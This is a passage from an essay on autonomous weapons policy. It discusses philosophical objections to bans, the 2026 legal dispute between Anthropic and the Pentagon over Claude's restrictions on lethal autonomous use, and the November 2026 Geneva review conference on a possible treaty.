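Bans are easier to reverse than Arkin's objection suggests. A country can leave the treaty against anti-personnel mines with six months' notice, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all announced that they would do so because they feared a Russian attack. Their departure is a problem for campaigners too, because it shows that a ban may fail just when governments most want the weapon, but it also means that a mistaken ban is probably easier to correct than a mistaken deployment.

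Sparrow replies that a ban based on disrespect need not wait for casualty figures, but this depends on how much weight disrespect carries. In the example, machines save at most 400 lives. Someone who thinks avoiding the disrespect matters more than preventing 400 wrongful deaths can support a ban immediately, because no evidence about lives saved would change their answer. If they think it matters only as much as preventing 100, they need to know how the machines perform. The right-reasons objection also depends on its weight, since Purves and his co-authors say other reasons can outweigh it. Sparrow's fallback argument also needs evidence about public attitudes. His reply therefore works for an absolute or very weighty objection, but he has not shown that his is either.

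### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a contingent objection led to a lawsuit. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The terms for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

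Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's best AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the company had offered to help make the systems more reliable, and that the weapons would also need oversight and safeguards that did not exist yet. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", which is much closer to an objection of principle, but he did not say this about autonomous weapons.

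Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth mainly objected to a company having the final say. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers and that they would never hold a veto over it. Three days later he accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for firms that might expose military systems to sabotage, and barred military contractors from doing business with it. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

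Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for the company. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in her case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic was not one. She noted that the company could not see, change or switch off a model once the military had it. Under her ruling, the Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but the wider penalties were "illegal and baseless".

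On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. It was applying a broader law, covering "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and was not reviewing Lin's decision. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation even without a bad motive, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. The majority accepted Hegseth's warning that restricted models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

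Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her view that Congress was worried about sabotage and did not mean to make contractors choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and being officially designated a security threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

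The rulings concern what a government may do to a supplier who thinks its model, Claude, isn't reliable enough to choose targets. Neither court had to decide whether the supplier was right. In effect, Anthropic had imposed a moratorium on its own product, while the Pentagon wanted to review uses case by case itself. Both had a reasonable claim to judge, since the company knows how its models fail, and the Pentagon answers to an elected government and knows what its missions require. They also disagreed about what counts as a failure. A model that refuses to attack could lose a battle or save a family that its operators had mistaken for fighters.

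Amodei did not say how reliable a model would have to be for his objection to no longer apply, so the Pentagon had no test it could try to pass. Contingent objections generally have this problem. A single company's refusal also has limited effect. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, its rival OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon.

### The Geneva conference

Governments had a chance to choose between these policies in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, when the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their five-yearly review. The treaty, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. It has 128 members, and any one of them can block a decision.

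Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. A larger group led by Ireland had asked for 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The month before the conference, 163 states in a United Nations committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, Anews reported.

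The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines and preferred to let each country impose its own controls under existing law. A 2018 US working paper had defended this approach on humanitarian grounds, arguing that autonomy could make attacks more precise and reduce civilian casualties. Shortly before the conference, Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned more generally against "quoting laws to men with swords", though IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* points out that he was not talking about autonomous weapons.

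Russia's delegation had defended the weapons in September as an advantage under international humanitarian law. In November it fought mostly over procedure. On the first day it blocked the agenda by demanding that observers, such as campaign groups, speak only at the end of the session. No other country supported the demand. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were deliberately wasting time, while the Americans wanted a text that everyone could accept, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

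The two delegations had already worked towards the same end in September. RBC-Ukraine reports that they spent about 15 hours amending a draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The removal matters more than the argument over the agenda, because the requirement would have excluded the weapons at the centre of the dispute.

More than 100 states wanted new law, and China, Iran and Ukraine were among those that supported a protocol or were willing to support one. Accounts conflict about France and Germany. In early November, the Guardian listed them among the countries seeking a strict timetable for a binding treaty, but RBC-Ukraine's summary of a later Guardian report puts them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which preferred a voluntary agreement.

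Negotiators announced a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol or remain voluntary. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding treaty was still open. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months when they want to.

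Until 2028, most of the world will have something close to the policy that Anderson and Waxman recommended, but with little of the sharing of standards they hoped for. The consensus rule also puts the burden of proof on countries that want a ban. They have to persuade every other member, including those already building the weapons, while an army that wants to field one has to persuade only its own government.

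Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments did this in the 1990s, when talks under that convention failed to produce a full ban on anti-personnel mines, and again in 2008 for cluster bombs. They could finish such a treaty without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.
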